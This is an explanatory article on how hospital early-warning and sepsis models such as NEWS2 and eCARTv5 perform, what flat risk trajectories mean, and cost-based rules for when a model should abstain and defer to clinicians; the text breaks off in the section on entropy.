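# How hospital early-warning models should handle uncertain patients: flat risk trajectories, abstention, deferral to physicians and waiting for more data

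## How early-warning models work and how they can be uncertain

An early-warning model is a rule or computer program that repeatedly estimates a hospital patient's risk of deterioration, which usually means death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Some models instead estimate the risk of sepsis, which is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Hospitals have used such tools since the 1990s, according to *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 systematic review. The tools now range from scores a nurse can add up on paper to machine-learning programs that run inside the electronic health record.

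An early-warning model calculates a risk score for one patient at one time, and the series of a patient's scores is a risk trajectory. Many trajectories are easy to act on because they stay low or climb steeply. Others stay near a middle value for hours or days, and the right response to these is much less obvious.

### From vital signs to an alert

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a simple early-warning model that Britain's Royal College of Physicians published in 2012 and revised as NEWS2 in 2017. The College's *Chart 1* (2017) assigns 0 to 3 points to each of six measurements (breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature) and adds 2 points if the patient is on oxygen. The total runs from 0 to 20.

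An alert patient breathing room air scores 4 with a respiratory rate of 22 breaths a minute (2 points), an oxygen saturation of 95% (1 point), a pulse of 96 (1 point), and normal blood pressure and temperature. If the pulse rises to 111, the score rises to 5.

The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) calls for new measurements at least every four to six hours when a patient's total score is 1 to 4, and a nurse decides whether to do more. At 5, the interval drops to an hour and the nurse requests an urgent assessment. At 7, the patient gets continuous monitoring and an emergency team. A single measurement worth 3 points also triggers hourly checks, whatever the total. How often a patient is measured therefore depends on the score, and a patient who stays at 4 produces a much sparser trajectory than one who stays at 5.

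A score that triggers a response in this way is an action threshold. NEWS has two main ones, 5 and 7.

eCARTv5 is a complex example, a machine-learning model that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for adult ward patients. Churpek, Carey and colleagues trained it on 901,491 admissions (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025). It takes 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing notes on the patient's condition, the time of day and recent trends. A gradient-boosted algorithm, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, turns these into a probability of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The program then rescales that probability to a score from 0 to 100, with thresholds at 93 and 97.

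eCARTv5 recalculates whenever a new observation enters the record. In its prospective test the median admission had 74 observations. Not every input is fresh each time, though. Where a value is missing the program carries the last one forward (for blood gases and lactate, only for 24 hours), and its most influential input is the highest breathing rate of the previous day. One bad reading therefore stays in the calculation for a day.

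Other models produce scores at fixed intervals. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, does so every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Every site had first tuned the model to its own patients, yet to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a score of 30 would exceed the threshold at only one of them.

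### How accurate the scores are

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), the broadest side-by-side test, compared six scores on 362,926 ward encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of encounters, the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care. The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the event above one without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

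| Score | Type | AUROC | Deteriorations caught at the high threshold | Median lead time at the high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | Machine learning | 0.895 | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Point total | 0.831 | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Point total | 0.829 | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI | 0.828 | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI | 0.808 | 53.7% | 1 hour |
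| Modified Early Warning Score | Point total | 0.757 | 64.9% | 5 hours |

The lead times need careful interpretation because Edelson and colleagues entered zero hours for every deterioration that a score missed. At its high threshold, the Rothman Index missed more than half of the deteriorations, so its median lead time was zero regardless of how early its successful alerts came. At the lower threshold, all six scores had a median lead time of at least 20 hours.

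Two of the investigators also hold a patent on eCART and receive royalties, and Edelson has equity in the company that sells it, which is a reason to want the eCART result repeated elsewhere. These financial interests have no obvious bearing on the more surprising finding that a free score from 2012 beat two commercial AI products.

Newer comparisons cover different sets of scores. Churpek and colleagues, an overlapping team, found the same order in 1.77 million admissions, with lower values throughout (0.834 for eCARTv5, 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for the Modified Early Warning Score). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the Epic Deterioration Index alone and found a value of 0.79, with individual results from 0.63 to 0.85.

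The comparison that casts the most doubt on machine learning's advantage is *Complex models, marginal benefits* (2025), which tested predictions of death within 24 hours across 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals. A machine-learning model scored 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS. The study also calculated net benefit, which credits correct alerts and subtracts false ones according to how much harm they do. By that measure, the model correctly identified at most 1.8 more deaths per 10,000 patients, so a better ranking of patients may change few decisions. The study's outcome did not include transfers to intensive care, so the gap could be wider under the Yale study's definition of deterioration.

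### Why most alerts are false

When an event is rare, even a good model produces mostly false alerts, and very few readings on a ward precede a deterioration. The Yale figures imply that death or transfer followed within 24 hours of about 1.1% of readings. Out of 10,000 NEWS readings, about 110 therefore precede a deterioration, and any alert on the other 9,890 is false.

- A threshold of 5 had a sensitivity of 51.5%, meaning it flagged that share of the readings that preceded an event. That makes 57 true alerts.
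- Its specificity was 94.5%, the share of uneventful readings that stayed below the threshold. The other 5.5% of 9,890 makes 544 false alerts.
- Of 601 alerts, 57 are true, or 9.5%.

That last figure is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that the event follows. With p for the share of readings that precede an event, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

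Raising the sensitivity only slightly increases the share of alerts that are right. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would produce 99 true alerts and about 495 false ones, so five in six would still be false. Raising the specificity helps more because it applies to the 9,890 negative cases. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of South Korean critical care physicians whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alerts should be right. For NEWS to reach that level at the same sensitivity, its specificity would have to rise from 94.5% to about 98.6%. None of the six scores in the Yale comparison reached 28.5% at either threshold; eCARTv5 came closest with 23.3%.

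A model's measured performance also depends on whether evaluators judge it by patient or by individual score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second Epic sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalizations. It gave 6 false alerts for every true one when they used only each patient's highest score, but 24 when they counted every score separately, as staff would encounter the alerts.

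How often an alert counts as correct also depends on how the event is defined. Pulick, Carey and colleagues, in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, used a physician review of 3,995 hospital stays in which an eCART score had reached the top 5%. The reviewers found a true deterioration in 2,480, or 62%. Part of that 62% probably comes from patients who got seriously ill and recovered on the ward, whom a count of deaths and transfers would record as false alarms.

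A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 10% of the patients it scores at 10% have the event. Calibration concerns every level of risk, including the middle, whereas positive predictive value describes only the group above the threshold. A calibrated model can still be useless. In the example above, a model that assigned 1.1% to all 10,000 readings would be perfectly calibrated on average but could not distinguish high-risk readings from low-risk ones. eCARTv5 was well calibrated at lower scores but underestimated the risk at higher ones. Many scores are not probabilities. A NEWS of 5 does not mean a 5% risk, and Tuttle and colleagues point out that the Epic sepsis score is not an absolute probability either, even though it runs from 0 to 100.

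### Alert fatigue and silencing

Staff who see many false alerts learn to ignore alerts in general, including true ones, a problem called alert fatigue. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes this pause and adds that accurate alerts can also disrupt care when there are too few staff to respond. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports that senior ward nurses in some British hospitals may call off the response to a high score, for instance when a treatment plan is already in place.

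The usual technical remedy is a silencing period, during which the system holds back further alerts for the same patient. Its length varies widely. *Prediction of hypotension events with physiologic vital sign signatures*, a study of low blood pressure in intensive care, used 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues simulated 8 hours, and *P-WIN deployment* (2026), on a model for children in intensive care, used 12 hours.

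Silencing repeat alerts is a particular problem for patients with flat risk trajectories. If a patient's score stays just above the threshold all day, and the model scores every 15 minutes with 8 hours of silence after an alert, staff get one alert and then nothing for the next 32 scores, although the risk has not gone down. Tuttle and colleagues modelled an 8-hour mute and saw the score-by-score AUROC fall from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They suggest this is because patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger early alerts that count as false, and these then mask the alerts nearer to onset. They tested a version of the model without local tuning, in one regional system, so the size of the drop may differ elsewhere, but the mechanism would seem to apply anywhere.

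### Three conditions that share the word "uncertain"

The most familiar kind of uncertainty is a score near the threshold. A patient with a NEWS of 4 is one point from an urgent review, and a slightly faster pulse would add that point. The decision can be hard even when the model's prediction is exactly right. A predicted risk of 9%, for example, is too high to dismiss and too low to justify treating everyone who has it.

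When an input is unlike the training data, a model may be unable to score it reliably but still output a confident-looking risk, such as 2% or 98%. COMPOSER, a sepsis model, labels such inputs "indeterminate" and withholds the score. Missing data can also make scores unreliable. Epic advises discarding its sepsis scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, because they vary too much. In the study by Wong and colleagues, that rule removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site.

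A risk trajectory is flat when its changes are too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, so identifying one requires a series of scores. A trajectory can be flat at any level of risk, and a patient who stays at a NEWS of 0 for three days is no cause for concern. NEWS has no input for trend, so it does not distinguish between a patient who has been at 4 since Monday and one who has risen from 0 to 4 since this morning. eCARTv5 does include trends. Edelson and colleagues think this probably reduces false alarms from long-standing, stable abnormalities such as an irregular heartbeat or kidney failure.

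One patient can meet several of these conditions at once. Six consecutive readings of 4 are both flat and near the threshold, though the inputs may be ordinary. It matters which conditions apply because they have different remedies. Another reading could settle a borderline score, but repeating the same measurements will not make an unusual patient more like those in the model's training data.

### What a model can do about it

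*Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) is the best-known proposal that medical models should be able to answer "I don't know". Kompa, Snoek and Beam observed that four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models since 2016 could not abstain, and argued that a model that could might prompt staff to seek human expertise or collect more data. The idea of a classifier that may refuse a case is much older, and they cite work on character recognition from 1957.

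A predicted risk can be uncertain in two ways. A probability near 0.5 signals low confidence about the outcome, and the estimate itself can also be unstable. In one study, researchers examined this instability in two patients whose predicted risks of heart disease were 55% and 65%. They retrained a simple model on 1,000 resampled versions of the data, and the standard deviation of the predictions was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. They would flag the patient with the larger standard deviation for more information before any decision.

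The 0.5 rule works poorly on hospital wards. Even above eCARTv5's high threshold, only 23% of readings preceded a deterioration, so the most uncertain decisions are those near the action threshold, which is far below 0.5. The article also presents only an argument and an illustration, and did not test whether abstaining helps patients. Neither point undermines the instability measure, since a prediction can be unstable at any level of risk.

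With that option added, a system has five possible responses to a new score:

- Alert: the score is above the threshold, and staff get a message.
- Stay silent: the model has made a prediction, and it is below the threshold.
- Abstain: the model withholds its prediction for this case.
- Defer: the system passes the decision to a clinician, with a notice that the model has not decided.
- Wait and measure again: the system postpones the decision until a new vital sign or laboratory result arrives. The reviewers in the study by Pulick and colleagues met false alarms from nothing more than a patient getting out of bed, whose heart rate spiked.

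When a model raises no alert because a patient's score is low, staff see the same blank screen as when it abstains, unless somebody tells them which has happened. In the NEWS example, 9,399 of the 10,000 readings raised no alert, and 53 of those preceded a deterioration. The absence of an alert therefore lowers the estimated risk from 1.1% to about 0.6%, which is modest reassurance. An abstention does not change the estimate, so a nurse who mistakes it for a low score is relying on a prediction that was never made. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, could make that mistake harder to catch.

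Kompa and colleagues would have the model flag each abstention and would allow it to keep displaying the underlying score. But these flags would add to the messages staff receive, and staff already ignore some alerts. A model that scores every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, so abstaining on 1% of them would add about one flag per patient per day.

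## What a flat risk trajectory says about a patient

A patient's vital signs vary from one reading to the next even when the illness has not changed, so any score built on them varies too. Calling a trajectory flat requires a measure of the trend and an estimate of this background variation.

### Measuring a trend

Suppose a nurse records a patient's heart rate every four hours and gets 88, 92, 86, 94, 90 and 96 beats a minute. The common trend measures give quite different summaries of these readings, as they would of a series of risk scores.

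| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change from the last value | 96 − 90 | +6 |
| Slope | Straight line fitted through all six readings | +1.2 per reading |
| Variability | Standard deviation of the six readings | 3.7 |
| Range | Highest minus lowest | 10 |
| Maximum so far | Highest reading before the latest | 94 |

The change from the last value is the easiest measure to compute and the least stable. In this patient it was −4 at the previous reading and +8 at the one before. Each difference contains the random error of two readings, whereas the slope is calculated from six, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them.

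Whether the slope is real depends on its standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone would shift it:

standard error = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

Here s is the scatter of the readings around the fitted line (about 3.3 beats), x is the reading's number, from 1 to 6, and x̄ is the average of x. The standard error is 0.8, so the slope is 1.5 standard errors above zero. With six readings, the usual 5% test requires about 2.8 standard errors. By that test the trajectory is flat, although the heart rate is 8 beats higher than it was 20 hours ago.

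More time could reverse this conclusion. If the same drift and scatter continue until there are 12 readings, the standard error falls to 0.28 and the slope is more than four times as large. With only three readings, the standard error would be 2.4, and almost no plausible trend would be detectable. A trajectory can therefore look flat either because the patient is stable or because there are too few readings to tell. The 95% confidence interval helps distinguish these cases. In the example it runs from −1.0 to +3.4 beats per reading, and the upper end would be a rise of about 20 beats a day, which is too steep to call stable.

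Researchers have not settled on one definition of a trend. In *Repeated vital sign measurements in the emergency department predict patient deterioration*, Quinten, van Meurs and colleagues (2018) fitted a line to each patient's first three hours of vital signs and measured variability by the range. Other researchers have measured trends over days.

### How long to watch

Murray, Kellett and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Trajectories of the averaged abbreviated Vitalpac™ early warning score* that ward patients need at least 12 hours of follow-up. They averaged the vital signs of 44,531 medical admissions in Thunder Bay, Ontario, over periods of different lengths, and calculated a shortened VitalPAC score from each average. This score is related to NEWS but leaves out consciousness. Early improvement was misleading, because patients whose average score over the first six hours was lower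 than their admission score died more often. After that, patients with a rising score had almost twice the mortality of those with a falling one.

*Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality* (Loisa, Kallonen and colleagues, 2022) cites Murray and colleagues' 12-hour figure as the time it takes to separate natural variation from a real trend on a general ward. That stretches the finding somewhat, because Murray and colleagues studied how soon after admission a change in score begins to predict death, and they did so at one hospital. The time may be different for a patient in the second week of a stay.

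Earlier work at the same hospital fits the estimate for medical patients but not for surgical ones. Kellett, Woodworth and colleagues (2013), in *Changes and their prognostic implications in the abbreviated Vitalpac™ early warning score*, followed 18,853 medical patients. By the second reading, a median of five hours after admission, the score had changed in only 5.9% of them, and the changes had no prognostic value. Changes by the third reading, at a median of 30 hours, did have prognostic value. Among patients whose first score was 5, the odds of death were 6.5 times as high after a rise of at least 4 points and 0.4 times as high after a fall of at least 4 points.

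In a paper of the same title on 18,827 surgical patients, Kellett, Wang and colleagues (2013) found that a change within about two hours predicted death in patients whose starting score was 3 or more. Surgical patients may settle faster because pain or the effects of an anaesthetic wear off, but this is a guess. In both papers, scores normally stayed the same over a few hours, so an unchanged score is informative only when a change was expected.

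### What a trend adds to the latest reading

Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson (2016) made the largest comparison of trend measures in *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration*. They used data from 269,999 admissions to five hospitals, with 16,452 cardiac arrests, transfers to intensive care and deaths. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and used the vital signs at the start of each block to predict whether one of these events would occur within it. They built their models on 60% of the data and tested them on the rest.

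Current vital signs alone gave an AUROC of 0.74, and adding trends raised it to 0.78. When each trend measure was added on its own, the slope of the previous six values raised the AUROC by an average of 0.013 across the vital signs, and the lowest earlier value raised it by 0.012. The change from the previous value lowered it by 0.002. An input that is mostly noise can lower accuracy because the model fits noise in the training data that doesn't recur in the test data.

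The averages hide differences between vital signs, which *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration* (Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues, 2019) tabulates. The current breathing rate alone had an AUROC of 0.70, the best of any vital sign. Adding the highest earlier rate raised this to 0.73. The standard deviation of the breathing rate, without the current value, had an AUROC of 0.71. A patient's breathing rate can therefore vary enough to be a warning even when it has no slope, which is a reason not to judge flatness by slope alone.

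Brekke and colleagues reviewed the literature on intermittently measured vital signs. They screened 7,366 records and found two eligible studies, the one by Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson and one by Kellett, who is also an author of the review. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the Churpek study and very low for Kellett's. In Kellett's study of 44,531 medical admissions, the average points for breathing rate rose from 0.92 to 1.46 in patients who died and fell from 0.24 to 0.10 in those who survived. Individual patients differed so much that none of the vital-sign trends reached statistical significance.

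Loisa and colleagues later studied trends in NEWS itself. They followed 11,331 patients who stayed at least three days on general wards in three Finnish hospitals, took each patient's median score for each day, and fitted straight lines to the groups. For deaths on days 4 to 7, the lines were:

- patients who died: 4.76 + 0.45 × day
- patients who survived: 1.98 − 0.11 × day

The starting level separates these groups far more than the slope does. Their average scores differ by more than 3 points on the first day, and the gap grows by about half a point a day. A rise of 0.45 points a day is also hard to see in one patient, because NEWS changes in whole points and would take about two days to rise by one. Only 110 patients died in that period, and the rise in their scores was only just statistically significant (p = 0.034). The groups also overlapped, with scores rising in some survivors and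 falling in some patients who died. Loisa and colleagues state that their averages cannot guide the care of an individual.

Adding a score's history to its current value has mostly improved prediction somewhat. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, a 2025 scoping review, describes three studies that added trend data to NEWS2. The simplest added the highest score of the preceding 24 hours and predicted death within a day moderately better than NEWS2 alone. *Comparison of risk prediction scoring systems for ward patients* reports that some scores began to climb 12 to 48 hours before patients deteriorated. One of these was SOFA, which grades organ failure. A rule using both its starting value and its change predicted outcomes better than a single reading.

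There is less evidence on trends in machine-learning scores. *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* (Leung, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined the Epic Deterioration Index before 1,987 transfers to intensive care, 236 of which were followed by death within 48 hours. The latest score predicted those deaths with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.635 for the change over the previous 24 hours and 0.563 for the score from a day earlier. The change did nearly as well as the latest score, but it partly reflects that score, because it is the latest score minus the one from a day earlier. The study did not test whether the change and the latest score together predicted deaths better than the latest score alone.

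*Early Physiological Changes Before Rapid Response Team Activation* (Kim, Gwon and Kim, 2026) reports a case in which the slope of a risk score distinguished patients but its level was misleading. The study included 549 patients in a South Korean hospital for whom a rapid response team, the specialists who attend deteriorating ward patients, had been called. The hospital uses DeepCARS, a deep-learning score for the risk of cardiac arrest. A day before the call, patients who later went to intensive care had a lower average score than the other patients, but their average rose faster, from 70 to 89 compared with 76 to 91 for the others.

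However, the result provides little evidence about flat trajectories. DeepCARS alerts were one of the triggers for calling the team, so a patient whose score had stayed low was less likely to be in the study.

### Why a calibrated probability need not move

When a model predicts a fixed outcome, such as death within five days of admission, it can be a good model without becoming more certain over time. A risk that stays at 10% all day does not necessarily mean the model has failed to learn.

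Write X(t) for the probability of the outcome given everything known at time t. If the probabilities are right, then:

average of X(t+1), given what is known at t = X(t)

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Suppose a patient's risk is 10% and a lactate result is due. There is a 20% chance of an abnormal result, which would raise the risk to 34%, and an 80% chance of a normal one, which would lower it to 4%. The expected risk after the test is 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 4% = 10%. If it were 15%, the estimate before the test should have been 15%. New information can change the risk a lot, but the expected change is zero.

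Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, apply this property to a patient's risk as test results come in. They describe it as an idealisation that fitted models only approximate. They also propose a simple check, which is to group patients by current risk and average the next change in risk within each group. If the model updates correctly, every average should be close to zero.

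Ordinary calibration does not guarantee that the trend in a patient's scores adds nothing to the latest score. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) proved in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that successive forecasts of one outcome must also be calibrated given all the earlier forecasts. Suppose a model uses only the latest vital signs, and exactly 10% of the patients it scores at 10% have the event. It passes the usual test, but the rate might be 14% among patients whose scores rose to 10% and 7% among those whose scores fell to it. The trend then contains information that the model did not use. If the model had used the whole history, it would have scored the rising patients at 14%, and the slope would have added no information.

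The martingale property also limits how much scores should move. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) derives a known level of volatility from it, and *Probability Paths and the Structure of Predictions over Time* (2021) likewise requires that predictions move neither too much nor too little. For a starting probability p, the squared changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.09 at 10%. If a patient stays at 10% until the outcome is known, all the movement comes in the final jump. This is legitimate, and it means that no measurement in between was relevant to the outcome. One can detect that a model's scores move too little only by looking across many patients.

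When an outcome can happen at any time before a fixed deadline, a flat risk trajectory can mean that the patient is getting worse. Suppose the risk of dying within five days is 10%, spread evenly over the period. A patient who survives the first four days has only about a 2% risk of dying on the fifth. The average across all patients is still 10%, but only because those who have died now count as 100%. A survivor whose risk of dying by the deadline is still 10% after four days has therefore become considerably worse.

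### Where the slope does carry information

Most ward models predict events within a window that moves forward with every new score, such as the next 24 hours in eCARTv5. Today's score and tomorrow's therefore concern different events and need not be equal on average. After an operation, a perfectly calibrated model might give 4%, then 2%, then 1%, a decline that staff could predict in advance. If a patient stays at 4% instead, the flat trajectory is informative about the days ahead.

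The slope of a patient's risk trajectory can improve the prediction of an event in the current window only if it carries information the model has left out. *Does adding risk-trends to survival models improve in-hospital mortality predictions?* (Wong, Taljaard and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 159,787 hospitalisations in Ottawa. It took a model that estimated each patient's risk of death every day and added the change since the previous day, the change since the current run of rises or falls began, and the length of that run. All three were highly significant (p < 0.0001), but in a sample this large a trend can be significant and still have no practical use. Adding them raised the model's concordance, a version of the AUROC for time-to-event data, only from 0.8790 to 0.8801.

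The result may not transfer to models that use less information. The Ottawa model was already accurate, and most stays were short, leaving little time for risk to change. eCARTv5 includes some of the patient's history, such as the lowest systolic blood pressure of the previous 24 hours and the highest recent breathing rate.

The martingale property does not apply to point totals such as NEWS, because they are not probabilities. Murray and colleagues found that low admission scores were more likely to rise and high ones more likely to fall. A calibrated probability of a fixed outcome could not drift predictably like this. Since high initial scores normally fall, one that stays high is worse than expected, which probably explains much of the prognostic value of an unchanged score in the Canadian studies.

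Points are also coarse. The Modified Early Warning Score assigns 2 points to any breathing rate from 21 to 29, so a patient's breathing rate can move across that whole range without changing the total.

### Low, middle and high plateaus

**Flat-low.** Among the surgical patients studied by Kellett, Wang and colleagues, 78% started with a score of 2 or less. Their in-hospital mortality was 0.5%, and it was not significantly different in the few whose score changed. This is good evidence that a low, stable score means a low risk. But the group is so large that it still accounts for many of the deaths. The published figures imply that about 40% of the surgical patients who died had started low. Among the medical patients studied by Murray and colleagues, 18% of those who died within 30 days had started low.

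*Modified Early Warning Score Changes Prior to Cardiac Arrest in General Wards* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2015) compared the highest score 16 to 24 hours before each of 380 cardiac arrests with the highest in the final eight hours. The score had risen in 178 patients, fallen in 69 and stayed the same in 133. Even in the last eight hours, 45% had a score of 2 or less. The study had no control group, so one cannot calculate a risk from these figures, but they show that a flat, low trajectory often precedes cardiac arrest on a ward, at least on this score. Some arrests, such as those from a sudden abnormal heart rhythm, may give vital signs little time to change.

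**Flat-middle.** Among surgical patients who started at 3 or more, mortality was 3.3% for those with the same score at the second reading and 1.5% for those whose score had fallen. The group included some high scores, so it is only an approximate guide to the middle. Part of the difference may also be due to chance high readings rather than trends. A patient whose true score is 2 can score 3 by chance, and the second reading corrects many of these errors. Two scores of 3 in a row are therefore better evidence than one that the patient's true score is 3.

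For a recently admitted patient, a mid-range risk score that stays flat is a mildly bad sign, because treatment should normally have lowered it by now. It is still weak evidence in any one case, since about 97% of the group with unchanged scores survived. Whether to act at once or wait for another reading depends on the downsides of each.

In a patient with a chronic disease, a flat score may simply reflect the patient's normal condition. Loisa and colleagues note that people with long-standing low blood oxygen meet the score's desaturation thresholds all the time. A steady 4 may be normal for them. Loisa and colleagues also cite research in elderly patients in which departures from a person's own baseline identified deterioration better than individual measurements did. A clinician who knows that the patient scored 4 at the last outpatient visit has information missing from the trajectory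 since admission.

A patient whose NEWS stays at 7 needs an emergency response because the score is high, and the lack of a trend is no reason to delay it. The plateau also means that treatment has not worked yet. Loisa and colleagues suggest that patients with high initial scores should probably stabilise quickly. However, their data do not show which patients had orders limiting resuscitation or intensive care, and for some of these patients a high, flat score may reflect an earlier decision by staff to limit treatment.

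### When the score is flat and the patient is not

The most common cause of a falsely flat risk trajectory is probably a lack of new measurements, because models fill the gap by carrying the last value forward. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* (Peelen, Eddahchouri and colleagues, 2023) reports that most early-warning protocols call for only one assessment every eight hours. A model that scores every 15 minutes will produce 32 scores in that time. If no laboratory result arrives either, all 32 rest on the same measurements, even though they look like a long, stable record on a chart.

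Copied values also make the statistical test for a trend unreliable. The standard error shrinks as readings accumulate, but copies add no new information, so the flatness looks much more certain than it is. Avoiding this requires counting measurements instead of scores and showing staff how old each measurement is. Some models, such as COMPOSER, take the age of a measurement into account.

Continuous monitoring fills the gaps between periodic measurements but gives staff more warnings to check. Peelen and colleagues compared a periodic score with an automated one calculated every minute, in 1,529 admissions to two Dutch wards. The automated score detected 55% of escalations of care and the periodic one 51%, but staff would have had to check 152 warnings per escalation with the automated score, compared with 21 with the periodic one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency,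 because the two scores used different formulas and nurses could already see the continuous readings when they calculated the periodic score.

Treatment can also hold a score steady while the illness gets worse. For example, a patient with an oxygen saturation of 94% on 28% oxygen might worsen overnight, and staff might raise the oxygen to 60% to keep the saturation at 94%. NEWS gives 1 point for the saturation and 2 for being on oxygen both before and after, so the total does not change. But the ratio of saturation to inhaled oxygen fraction has fallen from 336 to 157, which means the lungs are working much less well.

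In the study by Kim, Gwon and Kim, this ratio separated the groups more clearly than any other measurement. In the day before the call, it fell from 383 to 167 among patients who went on to intensive care and from 369 to 260 among those who stayed on the ward. eCARTv5 can detect such a change because the percentage of oxygen is one of its main inputs. One modified version of NEWS2 in the scoping review added two more categories of oxygen therapy.

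Treatment may also make an earlier warning look false. Kim, Gwon and Kim think this could be why the patients who stayed on the ward had the higher DeepCARS scores a day before the call. In what they call a "treated alert", staff may have noticed the high scores and responded. The researchers had no record of what staff did, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, a plateau under active treatment is less reassuring than the same plateau without treatment, since the score might rise if the treatment stopped.

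Finally, a risk score can stay flat because opposite changes cancel out. On the Modified Early Warning Score, a heart rate of 115 scores 2 points and a breathing rate of 14 scores 0. If the heart rate drops to 95 after pain relief while the breathing rate climbs to 24, the heart rate scores 0 and the breathing rate scores 2. The total is 2 both times if the other measurements are normal.

This patient has probably got worse, because in the data of Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson, the current breathing rate predicted deterioration better than the current heart rate (an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.63). A machine-learning model can give the two changes different weights, but it still reduces them to one number, and some combination of changes will always leave that number the same. Clinicians can catch such changes by looking at the individual vital signs whenever the score has stayed the same.

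## Rules for deciding when a model should abstain

Some rules for when a model should abstain compare how bad each possible mistake would be. Others start from an error rate the hospital will tolerate or the number of cases staff have time to review. Nearly all rely on the model's own risk estimates, so a model with poor estimates will also abstain on the wrong patients.

### The cost-based rule

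C. K. Chow published the standard rule for abstaining in 1970. A classifier that follows it predicts the most likely class when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains, which minimises the expected loss (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, 2026).

With unequal costs, the derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose a patient's risk of deterioration is p and correct decisions cost nothing. A missed case costs 10 units, a needless work-up costs 1, and a review by a clinician costs 0.5. These values are only illustrative. The expected costs are:

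- stay silent: 10 × p
- alert and work the patient up: 1 × (1 − p)
- abstain and ask for a review: 0.5

Without the option of a review, alerting has a lower expected loss than staying silent when 1 − p is less than 10p, that is, when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

If the model abstains and requests a review, the expected loss is 0.5. Silence has an expected loss of 10p, where p is the patient's risk, so abstaining is better than silence once the risk exceeds 5%. An alert has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining is better than alerting until the risk reaches 50%. The model should therefore stay silent below 5%, abstain between 5% and 50%, and alert above 50%. Abstaining helps most near the old threshold. At a risk of 9%, silence and an alert each have an expected loss of about 0.9, so a review reduces the loss by 0.4. At 40%,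 an alert has an expected loss of 0.6, and a review reduces it by only 0.1.

If m is the cost of a missed case, f the cost of a needless work-up and r the cost of a review, the model should abstain when:

r/m < p < 1 − r/f

As reviews get dearer, this band shrinks from both ends:

| Cost of a review | Abstain between |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% and 80% |
| 0.5 | 5% and 50% |
| 0.7 | 7% and 30% |
| 0.8 | 8% and 20% |
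| 0.9 | 9% and 10% |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) or more | never |

The abstention band vanishes when the penalty for a review reaches 10/11, because no patient's best guess has a higher expected penalty. The upper end of the band moves much faster than the lower end because a needless work-up has a small penalty. If a review has a penalty of 0.9 and a needless work-up has a penalty of 1, using a review to avoid a work-up makes sense only if the work-up is almost certainly needless.

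Hospitals rarely know what these penalties should be, and the penalty for a review varies. One doctor covering several wards at night has less time for reviews than a full team at noon, so the abstention band should probably be narrower at night. A fixed penalty also assumes that the reviewer always makes the right decision, while rules that model the physician's accuracy allow for mistakes.

On a ward, an abstention band from 5% to 50% would contain many of the cases that now trigger alerts. For example, alerts above eCARTv5's high threshold are right 23% of the time on average. Under this rule, such an alert should prompt a clinician to assess the patient, not to start treatment. NEWS already works this way at a score of 5. An alert and an abstention therefore differ less on a ward than in tasks where the model's answer is final.

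Many systems use entropy instead of costs. Entropy measures how undecided a probability is, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

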